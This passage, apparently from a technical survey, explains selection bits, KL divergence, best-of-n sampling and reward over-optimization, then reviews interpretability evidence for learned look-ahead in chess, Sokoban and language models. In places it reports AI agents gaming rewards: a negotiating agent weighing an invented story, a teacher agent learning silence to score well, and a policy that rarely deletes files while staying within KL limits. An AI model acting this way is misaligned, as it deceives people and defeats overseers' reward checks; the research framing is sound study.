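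A realistic prediction can still be useless for choosing between actions. Suppose a user wants to reserve a hotel room without paying yet, and the page has buttons for "Continue" and "Book now". If the model predicts "a booking page appears" for both, the judge might give each 0.7. If it predicts that one button opens a form and the other charges the user's card, the judge might give 0.8 and 0.1. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that a prediction should help distinguish the outcomes of competing actions. Its training data therefore includes several actions for the same page, each paired with the resulting page.

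An agent using a website may be dealing with other people. Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle for a user, and the seller wants £60. The agent considers offering £45, either plainly or with an invented story about a cheaper bicycle elsewhere. Its world model predicts that the seller will accept with probability 0.3 after the plain offer and 0.6 after the story. A judge that sees only the predicted next page will score the story higher, for the same reason that the search for renewals selected the false warning. A judge that also reads the message could penalize the story as dishonest, but only if it can tell that the other bicycle doesn't exist.

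## Measuring how much selection a system performs

The agent seeking a cheaper bicycle compared two messages. If it had compared 10,000 using the same score, it would probably have found one with a higher predicted chance of success, but that message might have been very unlike what its language model usually writes. Researchers measure this selection pressure in two main ways. *Selection bits* measure how unlikely a result that good would be by default, and *KL divergence* measures how far a system's outputs have moved from those of the model it started with.

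### Selection bits

Yudkowsky proposed the first measure in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. For an outcome x,

selection bits = log₂(1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x)),

where P is the default probability. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system achieves the second best, P is 2/8 and the system gets 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result gets about 20. Each extra bit means that a result this good would be half as likely by default.

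The measure depends only on how outcomes are ranked. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which restates the measure, points out that achieving the second-best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The paper tries to correct this by using utilities measured from the worst outcome, but adding an extremely bad outcome to the list can then push the result towards zero, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

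The observer also has to know the ranking. Any sequence of 30 coin flips would score 30 bits if someone had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer, which is close to Dennett's, is that a goal is worth assuming only if it makes the events shorter to describe.

### KL divergence from a base policy

For a language model, an obvious default is the *base policy*, the model before the search or training whose effect is in question. If π₀ is the base policy and π is the new one, then

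KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π.

Natural logarithms give the result in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the base policy answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the new policy answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. When the new policy is answering, each answer gives an observer this much evidence, on average, that it came from the new policy rather than the base policy.

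The order of the two policies matters. The divergence of the base policy from the new one is 0.51 nats. The divergence of the new policy from the base policy is infinite if the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does. Unlike selection bits, KL divergence involves no ranking, so a policy that answered "no" 90 per cent of the time would also be 0.37 nats from the base policy.

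### Three numbers for best-of-16

*Best-of-n* sampling is the simplest run-time search. A program draws n complete outputs from the base policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose n is 16 and no two outputs have the same score.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the resulting policy as

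π(y) = n × Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × π₀(y),

where Q(y) is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than y. The very best output becomes 16 times as probable as before. One at the 90th percentile becomes 16 × 0.9¹⁵ = 3.3 times as probable, and one at the median keeps only about a two-thousandth of its original probability. Everything below the 83rd percentile becomes less likely.

The table gives three measures of this change, all in bits.

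| Candidates | log₂ n | Expected selection bits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8.5 |

The 4 bits in the first column are the information needed to specify which of the 16 candidates was selected. They are also an upper limit, because selection can make an output at most 2⁴ times as probable.

Selection bits measure how surprising the winner's rank would be for a single draw from the base policy. For the best of n candidates, their expected value is H(n)/ln 2, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With 16 candidates, the worst averages 1/16 nats, and successive steps up the ranking add 1/15, 1/14, and so on up to 1, for a total of H(16) = 3.38 nats, or 4.9 bits. A single draw with no selection still averages 1.4 bits, because half of all draws are above the median and a few are far above it. Seeing one result of 1.4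 bits therefore gives an observer no reason to suspect a search.

The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for 16 candidates is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits. This is the average logarithm of the factor by which the search raised the probability of the output it returned. The factor reaches 16 only at the very top of the base policy's range, and the winner is usually somewhat below that, so the average is less than log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

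Best-of-16 beats a single draw from the base policy with probability 16/17, or 94 per cent. Gui and colleagues prove that no policy with the same divergence from the base policy has a win rate even one percentage point higher than best-of-n's.

### When candidates repeat

Many papers treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be lower by any amount.

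Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With 16 draws the good output is almost certain, so its probability has roughly doubled and the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000, but the true divergence stays at 0.69 because a probability of one half can't do more than double. Selection bits are also limited to 1 here, since half of all draws are already as good as possible.

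The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to be drawn twice. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for 16 draws is below 0.0005 nats, according to a bound by Beirami and colleagues. The formula therefore suits long answers much better than one-word answers. For cases where repeats are likely, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the base policy's probability for the winning output.

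### Reinforcement learning as exponential tilting

Instead of filtering a model's outputs, engineers can train the model to produce high-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for leaving the base policy, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the price of one nat. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

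where r(y) is the reward for output y. This is *exponential tilting*. An output whose reward is higher than another's by β has its odds against that other output multiplied by e, or about 2.7.

In the earlier example of two summaries of a medical trial, the base policy gave "The evidence is weak" a probability of 0.36 and "The drug clearly works" 0.30, while the reward model scored them 0.5 and 0.7. With β at 1, the odds of the second summary against the first are (0.30/0.36) × exp(0.2) = 1.02, so the two are about equally likely. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to (0.30/0.36) × exp(2) = 6.2. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same formula to explain how a wrong reward does harm. If two samples start out equally likely, the worse one becomes more probable whenever the reward model scores it higher.

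Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n and exponential tilting both reweight the base policy in favour of high scores. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas tilting also uses their size. Doubling every score would leave the answers from best-of-16 unchanged, but it would change the tilted policy as if β had halved. Real training only approximates the tilted policy, and researchers disagree about whether it can also add abilities that the base model lacks.

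### Reward over-optimization

More selection produces better outputs only as long as the score tracks their quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where it stops doing so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the *gold* reward. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimized a language model's answers against the proxies.

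The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

- for best-of-n, d × (a − b × d);
- for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × ln d).

For instance, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates, the gold reward falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

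As with beam search, random errors in the score don't explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Gao and colleagues think the proxy fails mainly on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training examples, it might give high scores to answers that are far too long. They also warn against extrapolating their results to models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, since theirs were too weak to do so.

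Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that

average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, K is 1.84 and the limit is 1.92σ. The average best of 16 normal draws is 1.77σ, so with a perfect score best-of-16 comes close to the limit. With an imperfect one, the gain depends on whichever is smaller, the divergence or the logarithm of the data. Moving further from the base policy than the data supports brings no benefit in this model and may do harm.

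They tested this by training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and searching through up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gain in gold reward grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxies, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly.

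The same rise and fall appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on school maths problems. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-n achieves an optimal win rate if the engineer picks n well, but is still vulnerable to a flawed score.

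### Softened best-of-n

One remedy is to trust the top score less. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a softened version of best-of-n in which the program samples its answer from the n candidates, with the softmax of s × score as the probabilities. When s is 0, every candidate is equally likely and the result is the base policy. As s grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

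If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence from the base policy is at most

ln(n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−s))).

For 16 candidates and s = 1, the bound is 0.90 nats. As s grows, the bound approaches ln 16, or 2.77 nats, which is loose because best-of-16 can reach only 1.84 nats.

Aminian and colleagues tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter model, prompts from a dataset for exposing unsafe answers, and another language model as the judge of quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. Their analysis favours ordinary best-of-n if the reward model is accurate, because softening then just discards good candidates. An engineer therefore needs a rough idea of the reward model's error before choosing s.

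The benefit of softening may also be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidates at a time. No single setting was best for both safety and completing the task under every type of scoring error.

### Disputes over the default

The number of selection bits can depend heavily on the default. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves and a program finds the only good one. Against a default of random moves, that is log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. Against a strong player who would find the move half the time, it is 1 bit. Yudkowsky suggests that people use a human default like this when they call a machine stupid, because solutions that are obvious to a human then add very few bits.

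In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader calls working out the default distribution "the entire problem, basically". The measure should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but someone must first decide how likely tacos are in each place. Another reader objects that an observer who knew exactly how a system worked would never be surprised by it, so the system would seem to do no optimizing. A defender replies that the default describes what the observer would expect if there were no optimizer at all. This answers the objection, but the result still depends on someone's beliefs as well as on the system.

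The measure also reflects the outcome, not the effort needed to reach it. If one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both presses take the same effort.

For a language model, the default is by convention the base policy. Measuring from there leaves out the enormous amount of selection that made the base policy write sentences rather than random tokens. An engineer can also use a later model as the default. If a company applies best-of-16 to a model that reinforcement learning has already changed, it can truthfully report a divergence of at most 1.84 nats from that model, however far the outputs are from those of the model before reinforcement learning.

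### Changes of style and changes of aim

KL divergence does not depend on what a system selects for. Suppose a base policy uses British spelling in half of its answers and American spelling in the other half. Training it to use only American spelling moves it 0.69 nats. If it instead recommended a company's own product half the time and a competitor's the other half, training it to recommend only the company's would also move it 0.69 nats, though most people would care much more about this change.

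A serious change can have a smaller divergence than a trivial one. Suppose a new policy matches the base policy in all but one conversation in 10,000. In that conversation it always deletes a user's files, which the base policy would do one time in a million. The average divergence is 0.0001 × ln 1,000,000, or 0.0014 nats, about 1/500 of the divergence for the change in spelling.

Gao and colleagues note that changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL divergence without raising the reward, while tiny, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to over-optimize, so they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that KL estimates did not reflect.

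### Harmful policies close to the base policy

A limit on KL divergence is nevertheless a common safeguard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that it is unreliable when the base policy only imitates people. Suppose a trusted person would never send a certain email, but an imitator that has never seen a similar situation gives it a probability of 0.001. A policy that matches the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. A policy that always sends the email has a divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator.

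Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new kind of event occurs, then do whatever earns the most reward. Before such an event, the imitator has no evidence against this. If the exception adds 20 bits to the length of the explanation, a policy that behaves this way diverges from the imitator by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its whole lifetime. Collecting more examples of human behaviour barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

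Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive, and capped its divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its permitted divergence on the first few silences, after which Mixtral's own predictions favoured more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of pairs, and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent.

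Ten nats is the divergence of best-of-n with about 60,000 candidates, so this budget allows behaviour that Mixtral would very rarely produce. The same budget seems much stricter when expressed as 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend judging the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

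The evidence for the theorem is limited. No real network is an ideal imitator, and a silent teacher is unhelpful but hardly dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also think KL divergence is a better safeguard than some alternatives, because a policy at a finite divergence from the base policy can't do anything the base policy would never do. They would prefer an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it, and asks a person for help when the explanations disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

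### The same divergence without the search

Best-of-16 requires 16 outputs for every answer. Gui and colleagues trained a network to imitate best-of-n with a single output, a process called *distillation*. They drew several answers to each prompt, eight in one experiment, and trained the network on the best and the worst. Training on the best answers alone improved the network only slightly, but training on both produced a high win rate with little change in the length of answers.

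If the distilled network imitated best-of-16 perfectly, it would give every answer the same probability as best-of-16 does. Both would therefore have a divergence of 1.84 nats from the base policy and 4.9 expected selection bits. But best-of-16 would generate and score 16 candidates for each question, whereas the distilled network would write one answer without a reward model. In Millidge's terms, distillation has amortized the search.

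As with the two tic-tac-toe programs, only the system that searches would respond immediately to a new score. Neither measure can detect this difference, because both depend only on the output probabilities, not on when the optimization happened. Even with a million answers from each system, someone could not tell which one was still comparing candidates, or whether the distilled network had learned to make its own comparisons internally.

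## Search that networks learn to run internally

A network trained to imitate a search might have memorized the results, or it might have learned to do some searching itself. Researchers can't tell which from its outputs alone, so they have looked inside networks whose designers programmed no search into them. One is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built like AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version that had learned from an earlier model's tree searches. This version chooses each move in a single forward pass, with no tree search, and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

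### What counts as evidence of search

Studies like this can produce three findings, which are easy to confuse:

- *Represented future moves*: the network's activations encode a move that comes later, and its present choice depends on them.
- *Compared alternatives*: the network works out more than one course of action, and its choice depends on how they compare.
- *An internal criterion*: the network applies a score to the candidates, and changing the score would change which one it picks.

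A network can represent future moves without searching, just as a train timetable lists future stops without comparing routes. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a learned optimizer must compare alternatives using an internal criterion.

Most of the evidence comes from probing, patching and steering. *Probing* trains a small classifier to read a fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations. *Activation patching* replaces the activations at one place in the network with those from a slightly different input and measures how the output changes. *Steering* adds or subtracts a chosen pattern in the activations and tests whether behaviour changes as predicted.

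Each method needs a baseline. A probe might learn to solve the problem itself, so researchers also train one on the activations of an untrained network or on the raw input. Even a good probe may find information that the network never uses. Patching and steering can show that the network uses it. But almost any interference might do some damage, so researchers compare the effect with the effect of patching elsewhere or adding a random pattern.

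### Future moves in a chess network

Leela is a transformer that treats each of the chessboard's 64 squares as a token, so the activations for a square can be examined separately. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the third move lands on h4.

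For each puzzle, they changed a single piece or square so that Leela preferred a different move but the weaker network was hardly affected. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and patched in activations from the altered one, a square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the *log odds* of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent only to 37 per cent.

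One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight linking those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, and 22 of them attend mainly to squares a knight's move away. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they used for this test.

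A probe on Leela's network predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a randomly initialized network. The 92 per cent figure applies only to difficult puzzles with one best line, all of which Leela had solved.

Together these results are good evidence that Leela represents future moves. They provide little evidence about the other two findings, and Jenner and colleagues state that they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play. When they patched the square of the opponent's reply, the effect was surprisingly small, even though the value of a chess plan depends on that reply. They suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles.

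### Two lines of play at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested directly for look-ahead along alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the square where B's third move would land often made Leela more likely to choose A first, and patching the square for A's third move often made it more likely to choose B. Leela's choice therefore depends on what could happen later in both lines.

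This is evidence that the network compares alternatives, but the comparison may be very simple. Leela computes a score for every move and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. If A and B are the only moves and both score 1, each has a probability of 0.5. If patching lowers B's score to 0, A's probability rises to 0.73 even though its score hasn't changed. The network might score each line separately and compare them only in the softmax, much as a router compares experts. The attention head from the earlier study also seemed to handle the two lines independently.

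Cruz found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though a probe predicted the seventh move only slightly better than chance. The same head responded to similar patterns of squares whether they came at moves one to three or three to five. This suggests a reusable mechanism, but Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the computation behind several candidate moves in a newer Leela network. They approximated its attention and feed-forward layers with versions in which only a few features are active at once, then removed features to see which ones affected each move. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move 28.8 per cent, a pawn capture 35.8 per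 cent, and another queen move 26.1 per cent.

One feature supporting the checkmate carried information about the bishop protecting the queen, and others represented squares that an enemy rook defended. Lin and colleagues traced Leela's hesitation to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of one of White's pawns. They conclude that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel, based on three measures of how much the pathways for different moves overlap and affect each other.

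This supports the idea that Leela evaluates more than one move. But a tree search also uses early results to decide what to examine next, and parallel pathways don't show that Leela does this. A program that tried every legal move would also have found the checkmate immediately.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

A network can find the right move and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela would have chosen after each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

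The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, although interfering with the network had somewhat smaller effects. Leela still represented the future moves of the correct line, and some of the probability it gave to the right first move depended on them. The late layers, however, increasingly favoured safe play over attack. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the solved ones. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

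Their study also bears on whether Leela uses an internal criterion. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, outputs a value for each position as well as move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues compared its values for the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela chose. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move led to the position with the higher value. A short program that ran the network on both positions and chose the move with the higher value would have been right in almost all of these puzzles.

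Leela has a useful score for positions, but when it picks a move in one pass, it doesn't seem to apply that score to the positions its candidate moves would produce. The late preference for safety affects the choice, but it looks more like a heuristic that usually works than an evaluation of each line's outcome.

### Paths through a box-pushing puzzle

In *Sokoban*, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Guez and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play without giving it a world model, and it rivalled planning programs such as MuZero. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network solved 4.7 per cent more levels if it received the first view of each level ten times before acting. A planner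 would be expected to improve in this way, but extra computation can help for other reasons.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a three-layer network of the same design, which runs through its layers three times for each move. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

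For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Across the grid, their predictions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five turns, giving the network 15 more rounds of computation, the predictions became more accurate.

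They then steered the network in 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with the same choice for a box. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. Steering the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. For boxes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. When they steered the first layer instead, the figures for boxes were much closer, at 56.2 and 31.5 per cent.

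The network represents future moves and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples. In one example, the network marks an attractive route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain these examples. In an open-source network of the same design, certain *channels*, each a grid of activations that matches the board, store the direction in which a box or the player will move from each square. The network builds its plan in these channels as follows:

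1. It marks directions on squares near the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. It places negative values at obstacles. These can spread back along a path and erase its last few steps.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the others.

As a simplified example, suppose two routes from a box have activations of 0.8 and 0.6 where they separate. If a wall further along the first route sends a value of −0.5 back to that point, the first route's activation falls to 0.3, leaving the second route with the higher activation.

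To check that the path channels matter, the researchers stopped them from carrying information from one move to the next. Doing this to all 59 lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because doing it to 37 path channels picked at random still lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent.

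This is stronger evidence than the Leela studies provide that a network compares alternatives. The network holds competing paths, and their relative strength determines which one it extends. It can also give up a path partway through, which is *backtracking* in the ordinary sense.

The strength of a path serves as a rough criterion. It falls when the path meets an obstacle, and the weights that continue a path straight are larger than those that make it turn. It is debatable whether this counts as the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues require, because much of the preference lies in the fixed weights. Some other channels mark the targets' locations. An experimenter could test their role by moving a target in those channels alone and checking whether the path follows it.

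The process also recovers from disturbances, unlike the small transformers that fit an inner rule. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the network changes its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. Taufeeque and colleagues' network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level, an improvement that would not occur if the network had only memorized levels.

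Bush and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned, without showing the agents the earlier results or letting them search the web. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did better with probes than with steering, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. This is only weak confirmation, because Chung co-wrote the original study and the study may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models.

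Sokoban suits this kind of search unusually well because the board and the network's activations are both grids, and repeatedly applying one local rule is enough to draw a path. The result proves that training can produce internal search, but not that it usually does.

### Planned rhymes and planned code

A language model might choose a word in advance and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next one. The second line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for that word, it ended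 in "habit".

The model had therefore represented a future word, and that word affected the line leading up to it. Two candidates were present at once, which is slightly closer to search. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model compared or scored two possible lines. It might have used "habit" just because the other candidate was gone, as with the two chess moves.

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that works for any model and task. They call a feature a planning feature if it meets both of these conditions:

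- it promotes a particular token that the model will write later;
- suppressing it early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the text.

A feature that promotes a later token but affects the output only just before that token appears is a sign of *improvisation*. Unclear cases are set aside, such as when the token already appears in the prompt or when suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

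Given the same couplet, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, wrote a second line ending in "habit", but no feature met both conditions. Features for sounds and for compulsion combined to produce the word only at the end of the line, so a rhyme alone is not evidence that a model planned it.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one Python task, it had to sort pairs by their second item, which has the number 1 because Python counts from 0. A feature for "1" was active well before the model wrote that number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its test. Across the tasks they examined, the model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next. The version without instruction training also planned, but less successfully.

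All of this concerns whether a model represents future tokens. A model that commits to "1" without considering anything else would meet the definition, so meeting it is not evidence of search. A negative result also may not rule out planning. Nainani and colleagues assume that a plan will appear as a feature promoting the later word itself, but a plan for the general shape of a sentence might not appear that way.

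### Changes of mind in a looped model

Looped models can repeat a computation, so they seem better suited to internal search. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, and shuffled the answers 25 times to rule out a preference for one position. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so they could read its answer after each of 30 loops.

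Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three loops in a row, another then led for at least three, and the second was the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. On a question about what starfish are, for example, the leading answer was first "fish" and then "echinoderm". In 72 per cent of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25 per cent, but their breakdown includes only the three wrong answers, so one third seems a fairer baseline.

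The model's probabilities also kept changing for 54 per cent more loops when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the model remained uncertain throughout.

Cui and Ye call this search and backtracking, but a simpler explanation also fits the evidence. Suppose early loops match words by similarity, and facts about starfish become available only in later loops. The leading answer would then change even if the model never tried out either answer. The leading move also changes across the layers of Leela, which has no loops. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues saw it go from queen moves to captures, then checks, and finally the correct sacrifice. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers could trace a negative value back along the rejected path.

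The reversals led to the right answer in only 52 per cent of cases. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 per cent higher with a reversal than without one. If that is a relative difference, accuracy without a reversal was about 39 per cent. They didn't intervene to prevent reversals, so the difference might come from the kinds of questions on which reversals happen. The probabilities show the model revising its answer among the four options supplied by the question. They don't show what criterion it used, if any, and a comparison of alternatives is only one possible explanation for the revisions.

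### Are models just collections of shallow rules?

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that language models contain an enormous number of short computations that overlap in the same parameters. Each handles a familiar kind of situation, and a quick selection process picks which ones to use. The essay uses this to explain how models can be so capable without behaving like relentless optimizers. In its author's experience, models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a better plan. The essay reports no experiments, and its hypothesis about mechanism is based mostly on observed behaviour.

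*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) instead addresses performance, claiming that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains similar enough tasks. The theory predicts that a task's rarity will affect a model's performance more than a person's. The paper's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules.

Failure at chmess wouldn't rule out internal search, however. If the new rules changed how a knight moves, Leela's knight heads would still attend to the old squares, so even a thorough search would follow the wrong moves. Success would be more informative, and Cruz suggests testing look-ahead on modified versions of chess.

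The evidence from games also suggests that shallow rules and search are compatible. Leela's preference for safe moves is the kind of rule the lookup-table view predicts, but the same network also looks ahead. In Sokoban, the search itself consists of very simple rules, each using only a few neighbouring squares. Together they form a search because the network applies them many times and lets paths compete.

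The lookup-table view is therefore most plausible for a single forward pass through a language model, where Millidge also expected powerful search to be difficult. Even there, one commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that later positions can attend to internal results from earlier positions, so more information passes between tokens than the words contain. The author also acknowledges an obvious gap in the essay, which doesn't work out how the theory changes when long written reasoning allows far more sequential computation.

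## Reasoning learned by reinforcement: open-ended search in text

A reasoning model can take far more steps than a single forward pass allows because it writes long working before it answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x, which equals 1 when x is π. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, never got this right when they answered immediately, but could work it out when told to think step by step.

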